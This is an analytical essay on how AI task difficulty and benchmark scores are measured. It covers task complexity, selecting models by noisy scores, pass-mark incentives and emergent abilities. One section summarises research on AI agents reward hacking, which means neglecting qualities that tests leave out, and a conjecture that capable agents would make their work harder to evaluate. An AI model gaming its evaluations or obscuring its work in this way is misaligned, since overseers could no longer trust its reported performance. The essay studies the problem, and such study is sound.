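| Above 0.9 | 552 bits | 168 bits |

A is easier at δ = 0.9, and B is easier at δ = 0.99. If the rule for the rare class were simple enough, A would be easier at every score. The reversal is not an example of Goodhart's law, because nobody has trained a model or tuned a program to beat a test. A tolerance can also hide a program's failure on the rare class. If class 1 were a disease, the program that scores 90% on A would miss every patient who has it.

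Now suppose the tester scores A by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes. Always answering 0 gets every common case right and every rare case wrong, so its score drops from 90% to 50%. A then needs 552 bits at a required score of 0.9, while the parity program still scores perfectly on B. This reverses the order of difficulty without changing δ. Changing the input distribution p so that both classes were equally common would have the same effect.

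Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that a task's complexity differs between any two universal machines (computers that can run any program) by at most a constant number of bits, α. For a given pair of machines, α is the same for every task and every required score. The bound holds because one machine can simulate the other, and α is essentially the length of the simulator.

No such constant bounds the effect of changing the scoring function or the input distribution. In the example, a new scoring rule raised the complexity of A at δ = 0.9 from 64 bits to 552, and a different rule for which inputs are rare could make that increase arbitrarily large. There are far more ways to choose a rare tenth of a large set of inputs than there are programs of any given length, so for most of these choices, no short program identifies the rare cases even roughly. Under plain accuracy, `return 0` would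 still score 90% for every choice.

The guarantee about machines also matters less for short programs, because the constant α is negligible beside a program of a billion bits but may be larger than a program of a few hundred bits. For example, a programming language with a one-character command for parity could make the program for B as short as the program for A at δ = 0.9.

Hernández-Orallo points out that if a tester rescales the responses in a way that keeps their order, some new tolerance will pick out the same acceptable policies. This holds if the tester rescales the final average, but it can fail if the tester rescales each item's score before averaging. Suppose program P scores 0.5 on every item, while Q scores 0.9 on half of the items and 0 on the rest. P averages 0.5 and Q averages 0.45, so a required score of 0.5 admits P and excludes Q. If the tester squares each item's score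 first, P averages 0.25 and Q about 0.41, so any required score that admits P also admits Q.

The mix of inputs also matters, as the weights of algebra and geometry did in the example with a pass mark of 60. But Hernández-Orallo notes that the proportions don't matter with zero tolerance, because the policy has to be perfect on every kind of input.

### Measuring the length of programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated conditional complexity for three openly available language models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. In the main experiment, they used each model as it stood after the first stage of pre-training, the long initial training on general text. They used three tasks, each with its own scoring rule. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they counted correct final answers. For English-to-French translation of sentences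 from the FLORES-200 collection, they used BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. IFEval combines requests such as explaining a concept with rules that a computer can check, such as writing only in lower case. Its score is the average success in following the rules, so an incorrect explanation can still get full marks.

The researchers used Python as the machine and didn't count the code of its libraries. A program's length was the length of its script plus any data or extra weights that it contained. They looked for short programs in three ways:

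- *Prompting.* The program places a few solved examples before each question, in one variant together with an explanation of the task.
- *Training on a small sample.* The program contains some training examples and trains the model on them when it runs. The examples take up little space because the model compresses them, and text to which the model gives a high probability needs few bits.
- *Adapters.* The program contains a small set of extra weights, trained beforehand, and adds them to the model. LoRA is a common technique of this kind.

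They counted only the length of the finished program, not the data or computing power used to find it. For each model and task, they kept the programs they had tried that no other program matched or beat on both length and score. These programs form a trade-off curve between length and score. The best short programs mostly came from prompting, the best medium-length ones from training on a sample, and the best long ones from adapters.

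Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo3 model to 72.2%. Gaining another 6 points, to reach 78.4%, took a program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as long, and even the longest programs did little better. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 model from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

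All of these lengths are upper bounds. The researchers tried to find shorter programs by combining adapters with training on a sample. They had little success, but they say this doesn't establish that their curves are close to the true ones. The method can therefore show that a task is easy for a given model, but not that it is hard. If the shortest known program is 4,000 bits for one task and 4 million for another, the second task may still have a much shorter program that nobody has found.

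The smallest figures also depend heavily on leaving library code out of the count. A program that had to include the code for loading and running a language model would be far longer than 4,358 bits. Even without that code, the scripts took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits depending on the method, so the script accounts for at least 2,080 of the 4,358 bits, or nearly half. The large differences, between kilobytes and gigabytes, don't depend on library code or script length.

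A second experiment compared models before and after post-training, the training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. Before post-training, the smaller Olmo3 model's best GSM8K score was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits. Its best IFEval score was 68.5%, with 25 million bits. SmolLM3's GSM8K score levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, scores were higher, and making programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to any of them. SmolLM3 rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

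A randomly initialised version of the smaller Olmo3 model scored at best 1.1% on GSM8K but 26.6% on IFEval, probably because rules such as "do not use commas" are easy to satisfy by accident. The model could therefore meet a required score of 25% on IFEval without having learned anything, but would fall far short of it on GSM8K.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data for both families of models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. To separate out this effect, they repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The overlap makes the GSM8K and IFEval results hard to interpret, because conditional complexity would fall whether post-training made existing knowledge easier to reach or put new information about these benchmarks into the weights. SmolLM3's post-training used about 150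 gigabytes of text, none of which counts towards the length of the program. Some of the fall could also be a Goodhart effect, if complexity fell more for these two benchmarks than for mathematics and instruction-following in general.

### The dispute over "superficial" adaptation

Vergara-Browne and colleagues developed the concept of task complexity to clarify an argument about post-training. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. One piece of evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to train a pre-trained model to follow instructions well.

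Critics replied that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took the hypothesis to mean that scores should stop rising after a little training, but found that on many tasks they kept rising with more training.

The two sides were partly considering different required scores. Results for the larger Olmo3 model support the hypothesis if the required score on GSM8K is 70%, since a few hundred bytes are enough to reach it. At 90%, the results favour the critics, because none of the programs tried on the pre-trained model reached that score. The same split appears at lower scores for SmolLM3, where no program brought the pre-trained version to 60%, while the post-trained version scored over 80%.

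The dispute was also about which methods of adaptation to allow. Chen and colleagues (2025) counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could use it after retraining just its last layer, and concluded that mathematical reasoning needs more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this method on the smaller Olmo3 model and found that other programs were shorter and more accurate. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what the last layer can extract.

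An adaptation can be much smaller than 1 bit per weight. Liu and colleagues (2024) compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about that size and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, 1 bit per weight is 3 billion bits. The largest training set in the experiments takes only about 30 million bits, so a program could store the data and repeat the training in about a hundredth of the space.

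The reformulated hypothesis is that a pre-trained model is (b, δ)-adaptable for many complex tasks of practical interest, with b relatively small and δ relatively high. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't define "small" and "high" numerically. They ask whether 1,000 bits and 90% accuracy would count as superficial, find no principled way to answer, and so study the whole trade-off between b and δ.

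Leaving the program length and score unspecified is reasonable, since any pair of numbers would have restarted the old argument. But it also means that no result can refute the hypothesis as stated, because a defender can always accept a longer program or a lower score. The word "complex" is also a problem, because it requires that no short program reaches δ *without* the model, and nobody knows how to show that for school mathematics. A program containing the larger Olmo3 model, which takes about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, gives an upper limit on the complexity of GSM8K at a score of 72.2%, but the true complexity could be far lower. The experiments therefore test only the half of the hypothesis that concerns adaptation.

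### Ways to avoid a single required score

One option is to describe the task without mentioning success. In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) distinguish a domain's intrinsic complexity, which exists without any agent acting in it, from its extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent's skills. They measure complexity by dimensionality, sparsity and diversity, to anticipate problems when a system moves from a simulator to the real world. For example, an underwater robot that worked in simulation may fail at sea because its sensors report far more distinct situations than they did in testing. These measures are useful, but they can't replace a measure of difficulty, because two tasks can have exactly the same inputs, and therefore the same dimensionality, and still need programs of very different lengths.

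Reporting the full trade-off curve is more informative, as it was with the success rates of models C and D. The curves for tasks A and B show that their order of difficulty changes at a required score of 0.9. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their framework to the release of model weights. If a model contains little information about a dangerous task at a given score, publishing its weights doesn't make that score easier to reach. Whoever decides on the release would need to choose that score and estimate how long the program would be without the model.

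A curve doesn't rank tasks, however, and some researchers want a single number. In *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, Pereyda and Holder (2020) defined a task as solved at 95% of the maximum score and looked for the smallest neural network that reached it. They later came to think there was too little information to justify any one score, and proposed summing the size of the smallest sufficient policy over all score levels. In the notation of task complexity, this sum is roughly the integral of C(T<sub>δ</sub>) over δ, or the area under the trade-off curve.

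The sum still depends on the choice of scale for the score, because it gives equal weight to equal intervals of the score. For task A it is 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 552, or 112.8. For task B it is 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 168, or 116, so A is slightly easier. If the tester instead reports the square of the final score, a required score of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and admits the same programs as before, so a measure with one fixed required score still ranks the tasks in the same order. But the sums change to 0.81 × 64 + 0.19 × 552, or about 157, for A and 0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 168, or 142, for B, so B is now easier.

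Pereyda and Holder can't find the smallest policy for each score, so they train many neural networks of random sizes for the same length of time, fit a straight line to the relation between size and score, and use the area under the line as their measure of complexity. Across five datasets, the method ranked CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, as the hardest and Cartpole, a pole-balancing problem recast as a classification task, as the easiest. The results were close to an independent estimate based on the information content of the images and labels. Measured complexity also rose with the number of picture classes and with the force of each push in Cartpole, since stronger pushes make it easier to overcorrect.

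These checks confirm that the method orders tasks as expected when people already agree on the order. They provide less evidence about tasks whose curves cross. A straight line is also a poor fit to a curve that stays level and then jumps. The area covers only the scores that the networks reached, so it may omit the most demanding part of a hard task.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, went the other way and asked users to set a required level of performance openly. They were comparing representations, the lists of numbers into which a trained network converts an image or a word. To judge a representation, researchers usually train a small extra network on it with a fixed number of labelled examples and measure the accuracy. The winner can depend on that number. Whitney and colleagues therefore fix the loss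 instead, which is a measure of error that is zero for perfect predictions. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest number n of training examples at which the expected loss is no more than ε:

min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }.

Here ε is the tolerance, on the same scale as the loss. A second measure, surplus description length, also accounts for how bad the predictions are before the loss falls to ε. It sums L(n) − ε over every n at which the loss is still above ε.

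Whitney and colleagues tested three representations of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

| Representation | Loss with 60 examples | Loss with 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on other pictures | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder trained on the digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

Of the three representations, the autoencoder (a network that learns to compress its input) ranks best with 60 examples and worst with 31,936. Sample complexity, here the number of examples needed to reach a loss of 0.1, avoids this reversal. With only 60 examples, it gives no ranking and shows only that each representation needs more than 60. This is an advantage because a loss of 0.70 is too poor a basis for choosing a representation.

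But the order still depends on ε. If extra data never makes predictions worse, then by the table's figures the autoencoder needs at most 60 examples to reach a loss of 0.75, and the other two need more. At a loss of 0.1, the network trained on other pictures needs by far the fewest. Whitney and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which the answer is the parity of the bits at certain hidden positions in a d-bit string. If a representation supplies the answer but is wrong 10% of the time, a program can be 90% accurate at once but can never do better. The raw string is useless at first, but slightly more than d examples are usually enough to identify the hidden positions and get every answer right. The noisy representation is therefore better when the required accuracy is 90%, and the raw string is better when it is 99%. This is the same reversal as with tasks A and B, but measured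 in training examples instead of bits.

The measure also depends on the extra network and how the researchers train it, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. If ε is lower than the best attainable loss, the number of examples is infinite. For research benchmarks, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as ε, which ensures that the target is attainable but ties it to whichever model was available at the time. For practical applications, they say that ε should come from the product's specification. Someone building an object detector may know that 80% accuracy per video frame is enough and that labels are expensive, which gives them good reasons both to set that required score and to count labelled examples. Measures that count human working time or money instead also need a required score.

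## Mathematical results on selecting models by an imperfect score

Even when everyone agrees on the required score, testers can compare it only with a measured score, which contains some error. The mathematical work on this problem mostly starts from one equation:

M = G + ξ.

As before, M is the measured score and G is the goal, here the model's true ability on the same scale. The error ξ (xi) includes lucky questions, faulty marking and anything else that changes the score without changing the ability. The share of a top score that comes from error depends mainly on how common large errors are.

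### Normally distributed errors

Suppose that ability G and error ξ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant. If a model scores 2, its expected ability and expected error must add up to 2. They must also be equal, because ability and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so the model's expected ability is 1.

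Now suppose a tester keeps every model that scores at least 2. The variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.414, and the cut-off is also 1.414 standard deviations above the mean. About 7.9% of models pass. The average of a normal distribution beyond that point is the height of the curve there divided by the share beyond it, or 0.1468/0.0786 = 1.866 standard deviations. Multiplying by 1.414 gives an average measured score of 2.64, of which half, 1.32, is ability.

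If these models took a second test with fresh errors, their average score would drop from 2.64 to 1.32, even though nobody tuned them to the first test. The best of 20 randomly drawn models has almost exactly the same expected scores on the two tests, so a laboratory that releases the top scorer of 20 versions should expect a drop of about this size under the same assumptions.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow unequal variances and let the error depend on ability. Let A be the variance of ability, B the variance of the error and C their covariance, which is positive if abler models tend to have larger errors. For a high cut-off m, the expected ability of the models above it is roughly

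m × (A + C) / (A + B + 2C).

With A = B = 1 and C = 0, the fraction is one half, as before. But versions of one model from the same training run may differ little in ability. If A is only 1/4, the fraction is 1/5, and four-fifths of the winner's lead is error.

The fraction can also be negative. With A = 1, B = 4 and C = −1.5, it is −1/4, so a higher score indicates lower ability. This might happen if the developers of weaker models did much more to inflate their scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that ability varies more than the error.

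With independent normal errors, a higher cut-off always raises the average ability of the models that pass, but it makes the score less useful for ranking them. In the equal-variance example, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71 across all models and 0.37 among those that score at least 2, because the cut-off removes most of the variation in scores but much less of the variation in ability.

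### Errors with thick tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how this correlation changes as selection becomes stricter. They call the Goodhart effect weak if the correlation among top scorers falls to around zero, and strong if it becomes negative. Most of their theorems assume that ability and error are independent.

The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution has a thin tail, so an error of six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of three. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that normal errors produce only a weak and very slow effect. If the overall correlation between score and ability is 0.99, their approximation implies that the score stays informative until the tester selects roughly the top one in 50 billion.

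Power-law errors have a much thicker tail. In a typical example, an error twice as large is about 5.7 times rarer, however large it already is. Suppose errors follow this power law, abilities lie between 0 and 1, and the cut-off is 4. A model with ability 0 needs an error of at least 4 to pass, and a model with ability 1 needs at least 3. Power-law errors exceed such a minimum by an average amount proportional to it, here two-thirds of the minimum. The weakest models that pass therefore score 6.67 on average, while the strongest average 6. Among the models that pass, a higher score now predicts lower ability, which is the strong effect.

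The strongest models are still about twice as likely to pass as the weakest, so the models that pass are better than average as a group. This advantage shrinks as the cut-off rises, and at a cut-off of 100 the strongest models are only about 2.5% more likely to pass than the weakest. As selection gets stricter, the average ability of the selected models therefore rises at first, then falls back to the average of all models. With independent errors, strict selection can do worse than moderate selection but not worse than choosing at random.

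If ability also follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the error, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1, because the very highest scores almost always come from exceptional ability. If the error has the thicker tail instead, the correlation becomes negative before it returns to zero.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors, that the fraction selected should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of ability. At a correlation of 0.9, this means selecting at least the top 49%. The rule looks too strict as general advice. In their example with power laws for both ability and error, the ratio is 1/256, but the strong effect begins only at about the top one in 4 million.

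Dependence between ability and error can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if worse candidates have thicker-tailed errors, strict selection can drive the expected goal down without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that thin tails don't rule out harm either. They study a rule that picks the highest scorer of N candidates, whose true quality lies between fixed limits:

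| Error | True quality of the top scorer, on average, as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Rises towards the highest possible value |
| Laplace (a thicker tail than the normal), independent | Rises to a plateau |
| Power law, independent | Returns to the average of all candidates |
| Normal, with the widest spread at low quality | Can end below the average of all candidates |

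A large N can do harm even when the score looks good overall. In one simulation where this happened, the score had a rank accuracy of about 83%.

### Errors in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores don't meet these assumptions exactly. A percentage can't exceed 100, so its error can't follow a normal distribution or a power law. The theorems also describe what happens as selection becomes ever stricter, but a ranking may contain only a few hundred models. In practice, it matters more how often errors are large compared with the differences in ability among the ranked models.

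Random variation in which questions are asked produces nearly normal errors, and with 100 questions an error of 20 points is very unlikely. Leaked questions produce a different pattern, since most models may gain nothing while a few gain a lot. Suppose 100 models have true abilities between 40 and 70, and two of them, with abilities of 45 and 55, have memorised answers worth 30 points. Those two score 75 and 85 and will probably take the top two places. A small group with very large errors is enough to cause this, even if the errors don't follow a power law.

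Independence is also doubtful, because a model that truly solves 98% of such questions can gain at most 2 points from luck, while a weaker model can gain far more. Developers who are behind may also have more reason to inflate a score.

The closest measurements concern reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate an answer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the tails of reward models were consistent with thin-tailed error, though they warn that future sources of reward may be different. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, letting each choose among up to 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers, and was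 correct 5.9 percentage points less often when choosing among 32. Three others did worse than a random pick even with only two answers to choose from, and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points. Harmful selection does occur, but it was uncommon in this sample, and choosing answers with a reward model may not resemble choosing models with a benchmark.

These theorems can't be used to calculate the size of the effect on an actual benchmark from published scores alone, because it depends on how much of the variance in scores comes from ability and how much from error. If the total variance is 2, ability and error could each contribute 1, or ability could contribute 1.8 and error 0.2. The list of scores would look the same in both cases, but half of the winner's lead would be real in the first and 90% in the second.

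A second test of the same models would help estimate the real share of the lead. If the errors on the two tests have the same variance and are independent of each other and of ability, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals that share, A/(A + B). But any error common to both tests, such as the benefit of tuning a model to the style of the questions, would be counted as ability. Gui and colleagues also point out that evidence from one pool of candidates can't guarantee that selection will work in a larger one. A score that works well among 100 models may still fail when someone picks the best of 10,000.

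### Incentives near a pass mark

Developers can also introduce errors into scores deliberately, and a pass mark affects which developers have a reason to do so. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model of inflated data, each extra point brings the same reward, so everyone inflates by the same amount, and a reader who knows the costs of inflating can subtract it.

Now suppose that only passing matters, the pass mark is 60, passing brings a benefit of 50, and inflating a score by *a* points takes effort equal to a²/2 in the same units. Adding 10 points takes effort of exactly 50, so inflation is worthwhile only for models that would otherwise score between 50 and 60, and all of these end up at 60. Models already above 60 gain nothing from a higher score, and for those below 50 the effort of reaching 60 exceeds the benefit. A reported 60 could therefore stand for anything from 50 to 60, so the reader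 can no longer correct for inflation by subtracting a fixed amount.

Uncertainty in the score spreads the incentive to improve across models on both sides of the pass mark. If the pass mark is 60 and the score has a standard error of 5 points, one more point of ability raises the chance of passing by about 8 percentage points for a model at 60, but by only about 1 point for a model at 50 or 70. Developers whose models are slightly above the pass mark therefore have a reason to build a safety margin.

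Through this effort, a developer may improve the model's real ability rather than game the test, in which case the pass mark influences which abilities improve. The best evidence for such a shift comes from schools. The No Child Left Behind Act, an American law, judged schools by how many pupils reached a "proficient" score. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, examined its introduction in Chicago's public schools in 2002, along with similar local reforms in 1996. After both, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement distribution, but not among the weakest pupils. The strictness of the requirement varied between grades and years, so they could look for effects of the standard itself. Their results suggest that teachers shifted attention to pupils near the current standard.

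The pattern appeared under two separate reforms, which makes it less likely that some other change in the schools caused it. But research elsewhere on who gains from such laws has produced mixed findings, and higher scores don't show how much more the pupils learned. The comparison with AI is only an analogy. A developer whose model must reach a pass mark on each of many tasks is in a similar position to a school with many pupils, and would gain most from working on the tasks where the model falls just short.

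### Tests that cover only part of the work

A test without a pass mark can also distort effort if it leaves out things that matter. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) analyses this problem for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers. Reward hacking means earning a high mark without doing what the mark is supposed to reward. The paper's mathematical model adapts 1991 work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the employee's tasks.

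Wang and Huang assume that an agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent behaves as if it cared partly about the evaluation and partly about what its designer wants. They prove that, under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into the qualities outside the evaluation, and that the work is worth less than it could be.

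Suppose a software repair has three equally valuable qualities: it passes the tests, it is secure and it is readable. If the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the best plan is to spend a third on each. If the evaluation covers only the tests, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the designer's wishes, it spends two-thirds of its effort on the tests and a sixth on each of the other qualities. The total value falls by about 6%. If the reward for passing the tests is three times as large, the loss is about 18%. The proof establishes the direction of the distortion, but the size of the distortion depends on numbers that someone would have to measure.

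Wang and Huang also offer an index for predicting distortions before release. They claim that, when all qualities respond to effort in the same way, the agent overinvests in any measured quality whose reward exceeds its true value. This does not always hold. In the same example, if the evaluation rewards security at 1.2 times its true value and passing the tests at 9 times its true value, the agent spends less than 5% of its effort on security because the larger reward shifts effort toward passing the tests.

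Their second result is that, under certain assumptions, the share of qualities covered by the evaluation provably tends to zero as tools are added. They assume that a fixed share of all pairs of tools interact and that each interacting pair adds at least one new quality to check, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. They also assume that checking each quality uses some minimum amount of the evaluation budget, and that the budget grows more slowly than that square. For example, if every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality, 10 tools produce 55 qualities and 100 tools produce 5,050. A team that can check five qualities per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

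The assumption about pairs of tools is open to dispute, although Wang and Huang call their assumptions undeniable. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage doesn't have to fall. Coverage also counts every quality equally, so an evaluation that covers 10% of the qualities might still cover most of the value. Wang and Huang conclude that the harm eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. This requires harm to rise whenever coverage falls, which their first result doesn't establish.

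An agent with more tools isn't necessarily more capable. For capability itself, Wang and Huang assume that effective coverage never rises as the agent improves, reasoning that more complex work is harder to assess. They conjecture that if agents can also put effort into making their work harder to evaluate, they will start to do so above some level of capability. Wang and Huang give a partial argument for this threshold but say they haven't proved it.

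They report no experiments but propose one for the result about tools. A researcher would give the same model more and more tools and measure the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. Those qualities should get worse as the number of tools grows.

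## Reanalyses that change the scoring rule or the required score

Developers who want a higher score usually change their models, but researchers can also change a result by rescoring a model's old answers under a different rule. The best-known example is a dispute about whether large language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they grow. The dispute isn't about Goodhart effects, since nobody had tuned the models to produce sudden jumps.

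### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extending the trend among the smaller models would therefore not have predicted it. In their typical graph, performance stays at the level of random guessing up to some model size, then rises well above that level.

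One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The small models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA family showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models of up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while some models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

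Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead people about what will improve them. With one worked example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model failed to beat chance on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google later beat chance by scaling PaLM, a model of the same general design, to 540 billion parameters.

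Wei and colleagues themselves warned that exact-match scoring could hide a series of small gains in a long answer. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that small models were already giving the correct answers a higher probability while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks.

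### Why exact match rises late

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a mathematical model. Suppose a model's average loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as its number of weights N grows:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)<sup>α</sup>, with α below zero.

The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, so p = e<sup>−ℓ</sup>. If an answer has L tokens, and an error on one doesn't affect the others, the chance of getting all of them right is p multiplied by itself L times:

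exact match = p<sup>L</sup>, while expected wrong tokens = L(1 − p).

For an answer of 10 tokens, the two rules give very different pictures of the same improvement:

| Chance p of getting a token right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match | At most one wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 99.6% |

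When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the number of wrong tokens falls from 2 to 0.5, but exact match rises from 11% to 60%. The slope of p<sup>L</sup> is L × p<sup>L−1</sup>, so an extra percentage point of token accuracy adds about 1.3 points to exact match at p = 0.80 and 6.3 points at p = 0.95. In the last column, an answer needs only nine correct tokens instead of ten, so the rise comes at lower values of p.

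None of these curves jumps, but using small tests and testing few model sizes make them look as if they do. With p = 0.50, a model answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and seeming to have no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues had only four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

A pass mark on a graded score can also produce a sharp jump in the pass rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the pass rate at scale s as the probability that a hidden score Z<sub>s</sub> exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the average hidden score rises from 50 to 70. If scores on individual items are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the pass rate rises from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 20, it rises only from 31% to 69%. The jump is therefore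 sharpest when a benchmark's items are about equally hard.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, which affects the size of the effect. With p = 0.80 and 10 tokens, the formula gives an exact match of 11%, but the figure would be 80% if the model's answers were always either wholly right or wholly wrong, and 0% if every answer contained exactly two mistakes.

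### Marking the same answers again

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on four- and five-digit answers rose suddenly as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, the improvement with size was gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model's exact-match score was above chance. As the formula predicts, exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

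They next looked for jumps across BIG-Bench, using an "emergence score" that divides the range of a model family's results by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. Results of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 have a range of 40 and steps of 10, which gives a score of 4. Results of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 have a range of 49 and a typical step of 1, which gives 49. At most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring rules in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

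The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules. If most tasks used them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The emergence score also rises when a model family has one large gap between model sizes, even if progress is steady. Schaeffer and colleagues add that searching so many combinations of tasks, scoring rules and model families would probably turn up some jumps by chance. They put the number at about a million, but the figures they give (at least 220 tasks, about 40 rules and about 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

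Their most direct evidence comes from image models, which nobody had thought of as showing emergence. They created jumps on purpose by changing the required score. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a suitable cut-off, larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Networks that read handwritten digits also improved gradually when scored one digit at a time, but showed a sharp rise when success required getting all of 6, 8 or 10 digits right.

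Schaeffer and colleagues write that only some earlier reports of emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that large language models may still have such abilities. This is a narrower claim than their paper's title suggests. They could not query several of the models in those reports, such as PaLM and Chinchilla.

### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained under a continuous measure, so the scoring rule does not explain every jump. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets at regular points during training. They plotted the results against pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the training text, rather than against model size. The three models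 fell on nearly the same curve.

On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese datasets, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and its Chinese counterpart using the probability the model gave to the correct option, which varies continuously, and the curve still bent at about 2.2.

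They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It had been falling before the loss reached 2.2, which looks like the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. But a lower Brier score need not mean more knowledge. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% scores

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

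A model that puts all its confidence in one option at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. It could improve its score to 0.75 by spreading its confidence evenly across the options, without any better idea of the answer. Du and colleagues found that the models did no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) says this shifts the debate from whether a measure is continuous to how it compares with a baseline for the task. A smooth fall in the Brier score does not establish a smooth gain in ability, which weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results, that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under that score.

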